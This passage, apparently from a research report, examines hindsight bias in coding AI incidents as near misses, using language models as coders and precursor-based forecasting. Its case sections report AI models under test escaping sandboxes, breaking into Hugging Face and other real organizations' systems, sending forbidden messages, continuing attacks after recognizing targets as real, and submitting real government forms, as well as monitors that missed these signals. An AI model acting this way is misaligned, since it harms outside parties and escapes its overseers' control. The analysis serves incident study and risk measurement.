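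Asking for reasons on the other side has better support. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Others learned that one diagnosis was correct, then estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing this. Fewer participants showed hindsight bias when they also had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be right.

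For a near miss, the coder should probably explain both how harm could have followed and how it could have been avoided. An analyst looking at the utility's login could write down one way it might have led to a poisoning and one way it would have stayed harmless even if the password hadn't changed. One or two reasons for each outcome are enough. In the experiments on ease of explanation, people treated difficulty in coming up with explanations as evidence about how likely an outcome was, so a coder who struggles to find ten harmless endings might conclude that the poisoning was nearly inevitable.

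Blinding is the strongest remedy where possible, because people can't be biased by an outcome they don't know. Before learning how the psychiatric case ended, the doctors in the study by Hadjioannou and colleagues identified a potential for significant harm and favored admitting the patient to hospital. They became less sure of that plan when the ending was not what they had expected. Anyone who interviewed them only afterwards would have underestimated how worried they had been.

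Blinded coders still need expertise in the systems they judge. A coder who has never seen a dosing controller may miss a danger that a specialist in 2024 would have spotted at once, and the researchers would then wrongly record it as unrecognizable. None of these experiments used AI incidents, so the remedies may not work as well there.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and credentials. A coder can easily fill in the harm field from these facts, but to code recognizability, they have to work out what people could have foreseen and when.

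Public forecasts existed, but most fit the event only in part. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes the intrusion as matching an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. The company didn't yet know whose agents they were, and supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its restrictions removed or a freely available one. In fact, the intrusion originated in a leading developer's own test, and nobody had directed the models to attack Hugging Face. The scenario therefore fits the break-in well, but not its origin.

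The same is true of a June 2026 demonstration that Matias and Zhang describe, in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm. A closer precedent came in April, when, according to KQED, a researcher dared an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from its sealed environment and send a message. The model did so, and then went further than asked. If Anthropic had published this before July, a specialist could have recognized the general danger of a model escaping its test.

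The record also includes dated statements from people who doubted the danger. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to the governor in 2024 about an earlier AI safety bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said in a 2026 interview that he and his allies were right. The text of the 2024 bill gives a coder better evidence of what they feared than the interview does. The bill mainly addressed mass deaths and crippled infrastructure, so the hack confirms only part of its supporters' fears.

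The most important evidence is internal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) includes a timeline. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages that the test rules didn't allow, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing. The models broke into Hugging Face between July 10 and 12. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

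An observer with the May team's information could probably have recognized that some outside system was at risk, because the agents had already broken their limits and reached the internet. The observer could not have known that the target would be Hugging Face. It is unknown whether the team actually recognized any danger, since people can observe something odd without concluding that it is dangerous.

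It is harder to judge whether the leaders who handled the July 5 incident could have recognized the danger. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to them. The published evidence is too limited to settle the question if the coder's observer has only the information those leaders had. For an observer with everything the company knew, the danger was recognizable several days before the break-in. The coder should choose between these observers before reading the timeline.

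OpenAI also says "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. This could mean that the signals were clear enough at the time and people missed them, or that they look clear only now. The danger would have been recognizable only in the first case. The company's first statement, on July 21, called the hack "unprecedented" and didn't mention what the team had seen in May. Perhaps the people who wrote it didn't know about that yet.

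OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This isn't a fair test of whether the danger was recognizable at the time, because the claim refers to the system as it was in late August, after OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make it better at spotting this kind of behavior. A fair test would run the early July version of the monitor on the same records, mixed with thousands of ordinary ones, and count the false alarms as well.

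Outside investigators can't settle the matter either. Mission Local reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only June 26 to July 13, which leaves out late May. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. If anyone at the company knew that at the time, the danger to outsiders was plain well before July.

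The view of California's officials belongs in a separate field. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. This means only that the event fell outside the law's narrow categories, but a coder could easily mistake it for a contemporary judgment that the hack wasn't very dangerous.

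The statements give little basis for estimating how likely escalation was. According to OpenAI, the models were trying to obtain the answers to a test. It is worth asking how much damage they might have done with a more destructive goal, but that question is about a different event.

### Incidents found only afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The two organizations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the access.

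The reviewers found the evidence in the company's files in a day, but they knew what to look for, so their speed doesn't show that the danger had been easy to recognize. The three incidents involved six runs. Someone reading 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding even one of the six, and would have needed to read roughly 15,000 for an even chance. Anthropic says that checking internet access before the tests, or monitoring them live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. That is a better argument that the danger was recognizable, because the company could have taken either precaution without knowing about OpenAI's hack.

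Even the informed search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of records. Anthropic later reported the incident, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding good evidence that the systems were real. This revision is mostly legitimate learning, because Anthropic could point to what had changed its mind, including experiments in which it reran the models from various points in the original incidents.

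Such reruns are unusually valuable for coding near misses because they can restart an AI incident from the middle, which is impossible with a reactor accident. One of Anthropic's models had stopped its attack on realizing that the target was real, and in July the company took some encouragement from this. When researchers reran the model, it went on attacking in most of the runs. That it stopped the first time may have been luck, so the incident now looks like evidence of vulnerability rather than resilience. The rerun result belongs in the field for danger as now understood, and doesn't show that anyone could have recognized the danger earlier.

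These cases also show why each judgment needs its own date.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 10–12 | First signs in late May, connection made July 20 | July 16, OpenAI's role July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April to July | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | September |
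| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 9 |

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, although it covers events from April to July. A coder who used that date when judging the April incident would treat the Hugging Face hack as already known.

### The visa applications

The last row of the table covers a case in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice version failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, the department processed none of them, and an official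 said nobody had compromised its systems.

Like the Hugging Face breach, this event involved a model under test doing something in the real world that it was supposed to do only in the test. Hoefer thinks it fits the new federal guidance's definition of a "control incident", which doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. A forecaster estimating how often models act outside a test in this way should count both events.

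The visa case, though, fails at the first step as a near miss of catastrophe. If the department had processed the forms, the likely result would have been some wasted work and a few false records. A coder with a dated file from May would have seen one incomplete application on a public website, and would very probably have put the chance of escalation far below one in 1,000. Nothing people have learned since justifies a much higher figure. If coders with full files rated it a near miss of catastrophe, the most likely explanation would be that it reminded them of the hack.

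A coder who ranked these two events by the strength of the official response would put them in the wrong order. California's officials said that the hack of an outside company fell below their reporting threshold. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and several other incidents, the White House spoke of "fraudulent" use of government systems and announced that reporting was now mandatory for all AI companies. The second response was surely stronger partly because the systems belonged to the government and because, by October, officials had read about AI incidents for three months.

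## Language models as coders of past incidents

Coding 60 events twice takes two groups of specialists, and the AIID holds more than ten times as many incidents. Language models can read all of them. The MIT Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker, which the company Arcola AI built and runs, already applies a language model to the AIID's reports. The model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the categories follow CSET's, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

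The scale measures harm that happened. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the water utility's login and a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody believed would presumably both score "negligible" on all 13 questions. The scores therefore can't be used to pick out near misses. But somebody could easily add a fourteenth question, "near miss of catastrophe", to the same kind of pipeline, and the answers would look as authoritative as the other 13.

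### Agreement with experts

The MIT Risk Repository reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The article meant to document this is forthcoming, and the repository advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative. For harm that happened, such agreement would be decent evidence of accuracy, because experts who read about the PocketOS deletion, for example, are unlikely to share a mistake about whether the data disappeared.

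Agreement with expert coders would be much weaker evidence of a model's accuracy on near misses, because the experts and the model may share the same later knowledge. In the worked example with 60 events, coders with dated files flagged five of the 15 that resembled a later accident, while coders with full files, judging as of the earlier date, flagged ten. If a model flagged the same ten, it would agree perfectly with the experts who had full files, but up to half of its flags would be due to hindsight. A model that flagged only the original five would disagree with those experts on a third of the 15 events and would look less accurate.

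Improving the tool can increase hindsight bias. The tracker's developers use spot-checks to find misclassifications and revise the tool. That is sensible for harm, but if the people checking near-miss codes all remember the Hugging Face hack, each correction would move the tool closer to the judgments they make in hindsight. A fair test would compare the model with people who saw only dated files, preferably people who rated the events before the later accidents.

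### Two routes for later knowledge

A language model can learn about later events from the reports in its prompt or from its training data. A dated file only keeps those events out of the prompt. If the model's training data include news from August 2026, the hack can influence its rating of the utility's 2024 note even if the file never mentions the hack.

Human coders have the same problem with their memories, but models have two advantages. A model can rate the same event many times in separate sessions with no memory of its earlier answers, so it can rate both the dated file and the full file without the first rating influencing the second. Researchers can also choose a model whose training data end early, but it's hard to find a specialist in industrial control systems who doesn't know about events since 2024.

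### Later knowledge in the file

Removing the obvious giveaways from a file isn't enough to keep hindsight out. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied tests in which a model diagnoses a patient from a written case. Test builders usually take the case from hospital notes written after the diagnosis was known, then filter out texts that name the diagnosis. Four models chose the right diagnosis from 50 categories for 25.4 percent of patients when they read information mostly available on arrival. That rose to 39.7 percent with case summaries written in the usual way, and to 45.3 percent with the histories in the discharge notes.

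Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts left the gaps essentially unchanged. The remaining clues were words such as "melena" (black stools, which suggest bleeding in the gut). Some patients may well have reported these symptoms on arrival, but the hospital data don't include the doctors' notes from then. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

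Incident reports probably have the same weakness. A 2026 article about the utility's login might say that the agent "broke into" the dosing network and begin with the password file because stolen passwords mattered in a later case. Deleting the words "Hugging Face" would leave that wording and order in place, so the article would still differ from one written in 2024.

When a model gets the full file, researchers can partly check which documents it relied on. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, labels each piece of evidence with a random four-character code. A system that cites the code of evidence from after the decision has clearly used hindsight. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on how often systems use hindsight, since a system can use later evidence without citing it.

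### Telling a model to ignore the outcome

The most direct evidence on whether models can set aside an outcome in their prompt comes from Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Jhang published the plan in October 2026, before the main data collection. The hindsight experiment used 90 everyday situations, each with two things that might happen next, and asked for the probability of each outcome under four conditions:

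- a forecast, with no outcome disclosed;
- a reconstruction after the model learned that the outcome had happened, with an instruction to set it aside and judge "from the situation alone";
- the same reconstruction without that instruction;
- the original forecasting question again, after the model learned the outcome.

The model received each question in a separate session. The table shows the average results when the model gave a single number. The third column is the sum of two differences that Jhang reports separately.

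| Model | Shift from forecast, told to ignore the outcome (points) | Shift from forecast, not told to ignore it (points) | Answer when asked the forecasting question again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 93% |
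| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94% |

With the instruction, none of the models showed the usual hindsight bias. Five of the six averages moved slightly away from the reported outcome. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause and notes that they may have seen these public test items in training. By comparison, Fischhoff's students still shifted about nine points toward the reported outcome when they tried to ignore it.

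Without the instruction, three models moved by almost 50 points. The shift is so large that they most likely took the question to be about what had happened, as a human coder might, rather than showing a subtle bias. A coding prompt should therefore state the judgment date and tell the model to disregard what happened afterwards. Leaving that out could affect the results more than the choice of model does.

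The good result also depends on the answer format. When gpt-oss-120b gave five weighted estimates instead of one number, its reconstructions were 6.2 points higher than its forecasts, even with the instruction. Asking for a range of estimates introduced the bias here, although it seems like a natural way to make a coder more careful.

The last column matters for the field that records danger as now understood. Two of the models gave only about a 75 percent chance to outcomes they had just been told about, possibly because they still treated the question as a request for a forecast. A model that sets later information aside without being asked will code this field badly, because the analyst wants it to use the 2026 teardown of the dosing controller. Danger as understood at the time and danger as now understood therefore need separate prompts.

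These stories were short and everyday, and the model learned how each one ended, whereas an incident coder has to ignore separate accidents spread through a long file. Evidence from more complicated records is less reassuring. Jhang cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who compared models' judgments of clinical timelines and found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when the models had seen the outcome.

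### Later knowledge in the training data

A model can find an outcome stated in its prompt and leave it out of its answer, but it can't do this with information spread across its training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. 201 of the questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and 276 were settled after every model's training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

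The models did much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen. The instruction closed 48 percent of that gap. Difficulty doesn't explain the rest, because people on Metaculus found the two sets almost equally hard. Questions from late 2024 offer a check, because GPT-5.1's training data ended before then and DeepSeek-V3.2's ended around the turn of the year. On those questions, DeepSeek's error score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (0 is perfect, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25). On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

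Reading the model's reasoning won't reliably reveal hindsight. Models trained to reason at length mentioned nothing from after their given cutoff in 98.8 percent of their written reasoning, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models. A reviewer who approves a near-miss code because its explanation cites only 2024 facts could therefore be approving a code influenced by hindsight.

The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress, and the Hugging Face hack was heavily covered. The utility's one-page note was probably never in any training data, so knowledge of the later accident could leak into its rating, but not knowledge of the note's own ending. None of these studies measured that kind of leak. Changing names and places in the file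 may not prevent it, since *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites evidence that models can see through anonymization in long documents.

A language model's training data can leak knowledge of later events into its ratings, but the effect isn't always large. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had current models and GPT-2, a model from 2019, rate identical texts about healthcare companies. If the current models had benefited from hindsight, their advantage over GPT-2 in predicting share prices should have been larger before their training data ended than afterwards. Over one and three months, the advantage was negligible and didn't shrink, and over twelve months the test was inconclusive. The effect has to be measured for each task, and nobody has measured it for incident coding.

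### Models whose training ends before the incident

If instructions can't remove knowledge from a model, researchers can use one that never had it. Several groups now train models only on text from before a given date, mostly to test financial forecasts. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of the same design, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and had them rate news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher when the model with the previous year's cutoff rated each headline, and 0.330 points higher when the 2024 model rated them all. The difference suggests that the 2024 model had learned some of what happened after the headlines appeared.

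This approach keeps the outcome out of the model's training data, provided the dates are right. The file may still reflect the hindsight of whoever assembled it, and a harmless ending recorded there can still make the event look safe.

The main drawback is weaker ability. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) report that their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.1 percent on seven tests of common sense and language, compared with 69.2 percent for an ordinary model of similar size. That gap is larger than their description of the sacrifice as very little suggests. After further training to follow instructions, the model satisfied only about 31 percent of simple checks, such as keeping to a required length. It can also take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, which is enough for the utility's note but not for the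 controller manual. The DatedGPT models are smaller still, and on a broad test of academic knowledge they scored slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Most of this weakness comes from DatedGPT's small size, since ordinary models of similar size do about as badly on that test. Whatever the cause, if a model can't follow a coding guide, an analyst can't use it to find out what a specialist could have recognized. A missed danger may only reflect the model's poor grasp of dosing controllers.

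Stated training cutoffs are also not fully reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff, partly because developers may add later data when they refine the model. Even carefully dated collections can contain later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

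For incidents from late 2024 onward, a more practical option is to keep using older versions of capable general models. GPT-5.1 has a stated cutoff of September 2024, a month before the utility's login. A release date is a firmer limit than a stated cutoff. Even if GPT-5.1's training data runs somewhat later, the model came out in 2025, so it can't draw on information about the July 2026 hack unless someone updates it or gives it web search. Models that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-120b, are especially useful because researchers can store them and rerun them years later.

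But each model suits only a limited period. GPT-5.1 could rate an incident from July 2026 without hindsight, but it would lack almost two years of public knowledge about AI agents that any competent observer had by then, so it would probably understate how recognizable the danger was. If researchers accept a lag of at most six months, they would need about 20 models to cover the ten years since Uber's car ran the red light. Yearly models are too far apart for that incident. A model whose training data ends in December 2015 misses almost a year of news about self-driving cars, and one whose data ends in December 2016 may include articles from the week after the event.

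Early models may be more useful for measuring hindsight than for producing the final codes. Suppose two models, one released before the Hugging Face hack and one trained on news about it, rate dated files on the same 60 events as before. Of the 45 events that resemble no later accident, the older model flags seven and the newer one eight. Of the 15 that do, the older model flags five and the newer one nine. The newer model therefore flags about 27 percentage points more of the events with a later parallel, but only two points more of the rest. The difference, about 24 points, is an estimate of what the training data added.

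That calculation assumes that any difference in ability affects both groups of events equally. A newer model might be better at spotting break-ins in particular, in which case some of the 24 points would come from skill. Pairs of models that differ only in their training text would make the comparison cleaner. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* is such a pair, with one model trained on English text from before 1931 and a modern twin of the same design and training effort. A pair with cutoffs in, for example, 2024 and 2026 would make the comparison cleaner for AI incidents too, if somebody trained models large enough to understand them.

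## Forecasting from incident records that contain coding errors

Forecasters who have no AI catastrophes to count may count near misses instead. Any errors in coding those incidents carry over into the forecast, whether a person or a language model made them. When the category is rare, as near misses of catastrophe are, the forecast can be wrong by far more than the coders' error rates suggest.

### Adding up escalation probabilities

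If every event in a period has an escalation probability, the expected number of catastrophes is the sum:

expected catastrophes = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If ten events each had a one in 100 chance of escalating into a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes was 0.1. If the events were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe was slightly under 10 percent. If they shared a cause, the expected number would still be 0.1, but catastrophes would tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one would be lower.

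The sum describes the past, as if the same events could happen again with different outcomes. To get a rate, the forecaster divides it by the exposure, the amount of activity that produced the events. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) used this method to estimate about 0.6 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for US plants from 1980 onwards, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. Counting accidents gives much less information, because there were none in those 3,440 reactor-years. The estimate implies about 0.2 accidents over the period, which fits the record. But even at three times that rate, the chance of seeing none would have been better than even, so the record hardly tests the method.

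A few events usually account for most of the summed probability. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, lists 63 precursors for 1985, grouped by probability. The top group holds a single event, presumably Davis-Besse, and the 39 mildest precursors together contribute less than 2 percent of the total. Exaggerating the danger of a mild event therefore adds little error to the total if the record contains probabilities, whereas a yes-or-no label gives every flagged event the same weight.

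The case for using near misses is that accident counts leave out most of the relevant experience. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examine how organizations learn when "history is not generous with experience", but warn that the methods they observed don't guarantee valid knowledge. In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) note that near misses can help produce accurate estimates when accident data are sparse, and use simulations to compare several ways of making those estimates.

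Near misses have also given real warnings. Analysts at a US reporting system for pilots noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the wake of Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed following distance. According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, the finding didn't reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents.

### Two ways of counting too much

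Even with perfect coding, the simple sum tends to be too high. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that it overestimates the rate of severe core damage. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared the sum with three other estimators on reactor events from 1990 to 1993. Since nobody knows the true rate, the comparison couldn't measure the size of the error directly.

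Double counting is one cause of forecasting errors. Suppose a town's water is poisoned only if an AI agent logs in without authorization on a day when the alarms are down. Over 1,000 days, a utility has 10 days with such a login and 50 days without working alarms. If the two are independent, the expected number of days with both is 0.5. A coder who lists the logins gives each a 0.05 probability of poisoning, which adds up to 0.5. A coder who lists the alarm failures gives each a probability of 0.01, which also adds up to 0.5. A database with both lists gives a total of 1.0, twice the correct figure. Counting only the logins avoids this error.

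Actual accidents can also inflate the sum. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, although the valve that stuck open could have closed. Suppose every event has a 0.01 chance of escalating, and a forecaster enters 1 for those that did and 0.01 for the rest. The average entry is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199,

almost twice the true probability. Treating an accident as certain because it happened is hindsight bias in numerical form. In the estimate that Wheatley and colleagues give for the whole history of US nuclear power, Three Mile Island alone accounts for nearly half of the total.

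### When the method works

The precursor sum is most reliable for a stable system with known exposure and complete reporting. US nuclear power comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Plants change slowly, reactor-years are easy to count, and the law requires operators to report certain events. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", since the inspectors stationed at each plant would readily notice a missing report. Even so, Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's risk models did not capture 30 percent of the more significant precursors between 2000 and 2010.

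AI meets none of these conditions well. New models replace old ones within months, so an escalation probability from 2024 may not apply to an agent in 2027. Many near misses never become public, and AI has no agreed measure of exposure comparable to the reactor-year. Suppose AI agents carried out 10 million tasks in one year, and that year's escalation probabilities added up to 0.1. If they carry out 50 million the next year and nothing else changes, the forecast should be 0.5. A forecaster who doesn't know the number of tasks can't make that adjustment.

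The method also assumes that catastrophes begin the same way as near misses. If the first AI catastrophe results from a deliberate attack with no failed attempts before it, counting unauthorized logins won't predict it.

### How 10 near misses become 27

Suppose a database contains 200 incidents that ended harmlessly. Ten had real catastrophic potential, with an escalation probability of one in 100 each, and the other 190 had practically none. The coders catch 80 percent of the dangerous events, which is their sensitivity, and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest, which is their false-positive rate. On average, they report

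0.80 × 10 + 0.10 × 190 = 8 + 19 = 27 near misses.

About 70 percent of the 27 flags are wrong. A forecaster who multiplies all 27 by a one in 100 chance of catastrophe expects 0.27 catastrophes, when the correct figure is 0.10.

If the forecaster knows both error rates, it is possible to work backwards. Call the true share of dangerous events q, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. The share that coders flag is

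observed share = s × q + f × (1 − q) = f + (s − f) × q,

and solving for q gives

q = (observed share − f) / (s − f).

Here the observed share is 27 out of 200, or 0.135, so

q = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05,

or 10 of the 200 incidents. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on disease screening. Researchers now apply it to labels from language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for that purpose, and *AuAu* (2026) uses it in a test of authoritarian leanings in AI models.

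The correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The table shows what the forecaster would conclude from the same 27 flags at different assumed rates, with sensitivity kept at 80 percent.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected number of dangerous events |
|---|---|
| 5% | 22.7 |
| 8% | 15.3 |
| 10% (correct) | 10.0 |
| 12% | 4.4 |
| 15% | Below zero |

An error of two percentage points in the false-positive rate changes the answer by about half. Errors in the sensitivity matter less, since assuming 60 percent would give 14 and assuming 100 percent would give 7.8. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that in content moderation, too, most of the error comes from the false-positive rate when violations are rare. This is because sensitivity affects only the few true cases, while the false-positive rate applies to all the others.

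Measuring the false-positive rate accurately takes a lot of data. If the coders wrongly flag 10 of 100 incidents known to be harmless, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 5 to 18 percent. The corrected count could then be anywhere from zero to 23. Estimating the rate to within two points would take about 860 such incidents, more than four times as many as the database contains. Even if the rates were known exactly, chance variation in the coders' mistakes would typically make the corrected count wrong by about six. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when coders flag dangerous and harmless events at similar rates, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

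This problem is worse for rarer categories. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, notes that when about one case in 1,000 is real, any false-positive rate much above zero produces more false cases than true ones. A rate of 1 percent would produce ten false cases for each true one. The study therefore applied the correction only to a preselected group of reports in which apparent cases were about a thousand times more common. AI researchers could similarly start with incidents in which a system had access to something capable of killing many people, but they would have to choose that filter without looking at which incidents resemble later accidents.

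### Where the error rates come from

Correcting for coding errors can change the counts substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to code 2,977 British police incident logs, then had people review a sample of the results. After correction, the share of logs with any evidence of substance misuse fell from 12.8 to 5.0 percent, but the share with strong evidence of mental ill health rose from its initial 12.1 percent. A forecaster therefore can't assume that raw counts are always too high.

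The "true" labels used to measure coders' errors are themselves judgments, because nobody can look up whether a harmless AI incident had catastrophic potential in the way a reviewer can reread a police log to see whether it mentions drugs. If the reviewers share the coders' hindsight bias, the correction leaves much of that bias in place. Suppose a panel checks all 200 incidents and correctly identifies the 10 dangerous ones, but also accepts nine of the coders' 19 false flags because they resemble the Hugging Face hack. The coders then appear to have a sensitivity of 89 percent and a false-positive rate of 5.5 percent. With those rates, the correction gives an estimate of 19 dangerous incidents, nearly twice the true number.

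A better panel would rely on physical or experimental evidence where it exists, such as a teardown of the dosing controller or a rerun of the AI agent. Coders with dated files can't supply the true labels for danger because they lack evidence that should inform that judgment. They are more useful for checking claims about what was recognizable.

Error rates also differ between kinds of incidents. Suppose 38 of the 190 harmless events resemble a later accident, and coders wrongly flag 30 percent of those but only 5 percent of the other 152. The total is still 19 false flags, an average rate of 10 percent. A forecaster who measures the rate only on incidents unlike the accident would get 5 percent and a corrected count of 23. Estimating the rate separately for each group would avoid this error, but it would require a large set of checked incidents from each.

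Some false positives come from the coding rules. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by hand. When they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they coded the incident as if the worst case they imagined had happened. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers assumed that the decision was wrong and caused the owner significant harm. This rule suits their purpose of mapping the kinds of harm AI can cause, but a forecaster who used the codes to count actual harms would overestimate them. A similar rule for near misses would be worse, because almost any incident has a catastrophic worst case.

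### Trends that exist only in the coding

Suppose coders review 200 harmless incidents in 2024 and another 200 in 2026. Each batch contains 10 dangerous incidents, and the coders catch 80 percent of them both times. A famous accident occurs between the two rounds, and the false-positive rate rises from 5 to 15 percent. The expected number of incidents flagged as near misses more than doubles, although the second batch is no more dangerous than the first.

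| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events | 10 | 10 |
| Expected flags | 17.5 | 36.5 |
| Corrected with each round's own false-positive rate | 10 | 10 |
| Corrected with a rate of 10% both times | Below zero | 23.6 |

The last row shows that the correction can make a false trend look steeper. If a forecaster measures the false-positive rate once, gets the average of 10 percent and applies it to both rounds, they would conclude that near misses of catastrophe had risen from none to about 24. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the same correction to study peer review, lists constant error rates among its assumptions, but there is good reason to expect the rates to change with hindsight bias.

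Changes in the definition can have the same effect. Sattison reports 63 nuclear precursors for 1987 and 32 for 1988, but the 1988 figure includes only events with a probability of core damage above one in a million. On that basis the 1987 figure was 33, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from the change in definition. The program has changed its selection rules and risk models so often that Sattison considers its reports unsuitable for judging overall trends in risk. AI incident data have looser definitions and less complete reporting, so they are probably no better for this purpose.

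The simplest check is to have the coders in each round also recode a fixed set of old incidents, without telling them which ones these are. If the 2026 coders flag twice as many of the 2024 incidents as near misses as the original coders did, most of the apparent trend comes from changes in coding. Researchers who code with a language model can keep the same version and prompt so that later training doesn't change the codes.

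### Why tests on old records can flatter a method

Forecasters often test a method by applying it to old data and comparing the results with what happened next. Jackson and colleagues consider such tests useful for AI risk models but difficult, because sources differ widely in how they report damage. Hindsight in the labels is a separate problem because it makes a method look better than it is.

Suppose a database holds 100 incidents from 2024, with 20 in each of five categories, one of which is break-ins by AI agents. A forecaster uses the rule that the category with the most near misses will produce the next serious accident, but the rule has no predictive value. If coders had reviewed the incidents in 2024, they would have labeled about two in each category as near misses, and the rule would have been right about one time in five.

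Coders in 2026 know that the serious accident was a break-in. They flag eight break-ins as near misses and two incidents in each of the other categories, so a rule that predicts the category with the most near misses gives the right answer. If the accident had been of another kind, they would have flagged more incidents of that kind, and the rule would have succeeded again. A worthless rule can therefore get an almost perfect score on past accidents. When the forecaster uses it to predict accidents in 2027, it is right only one time in five, because the coders don't yet know what will happen.

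After an accident, aviation analysts routinely search their records for near accidents under similar conditions. This is a sensible way to look for causes, but a near accident found this way doesn't count as a successful prediction. The warning about Boeing 757s was a successful prediction because the analysts noticed the pattern before the accidents.

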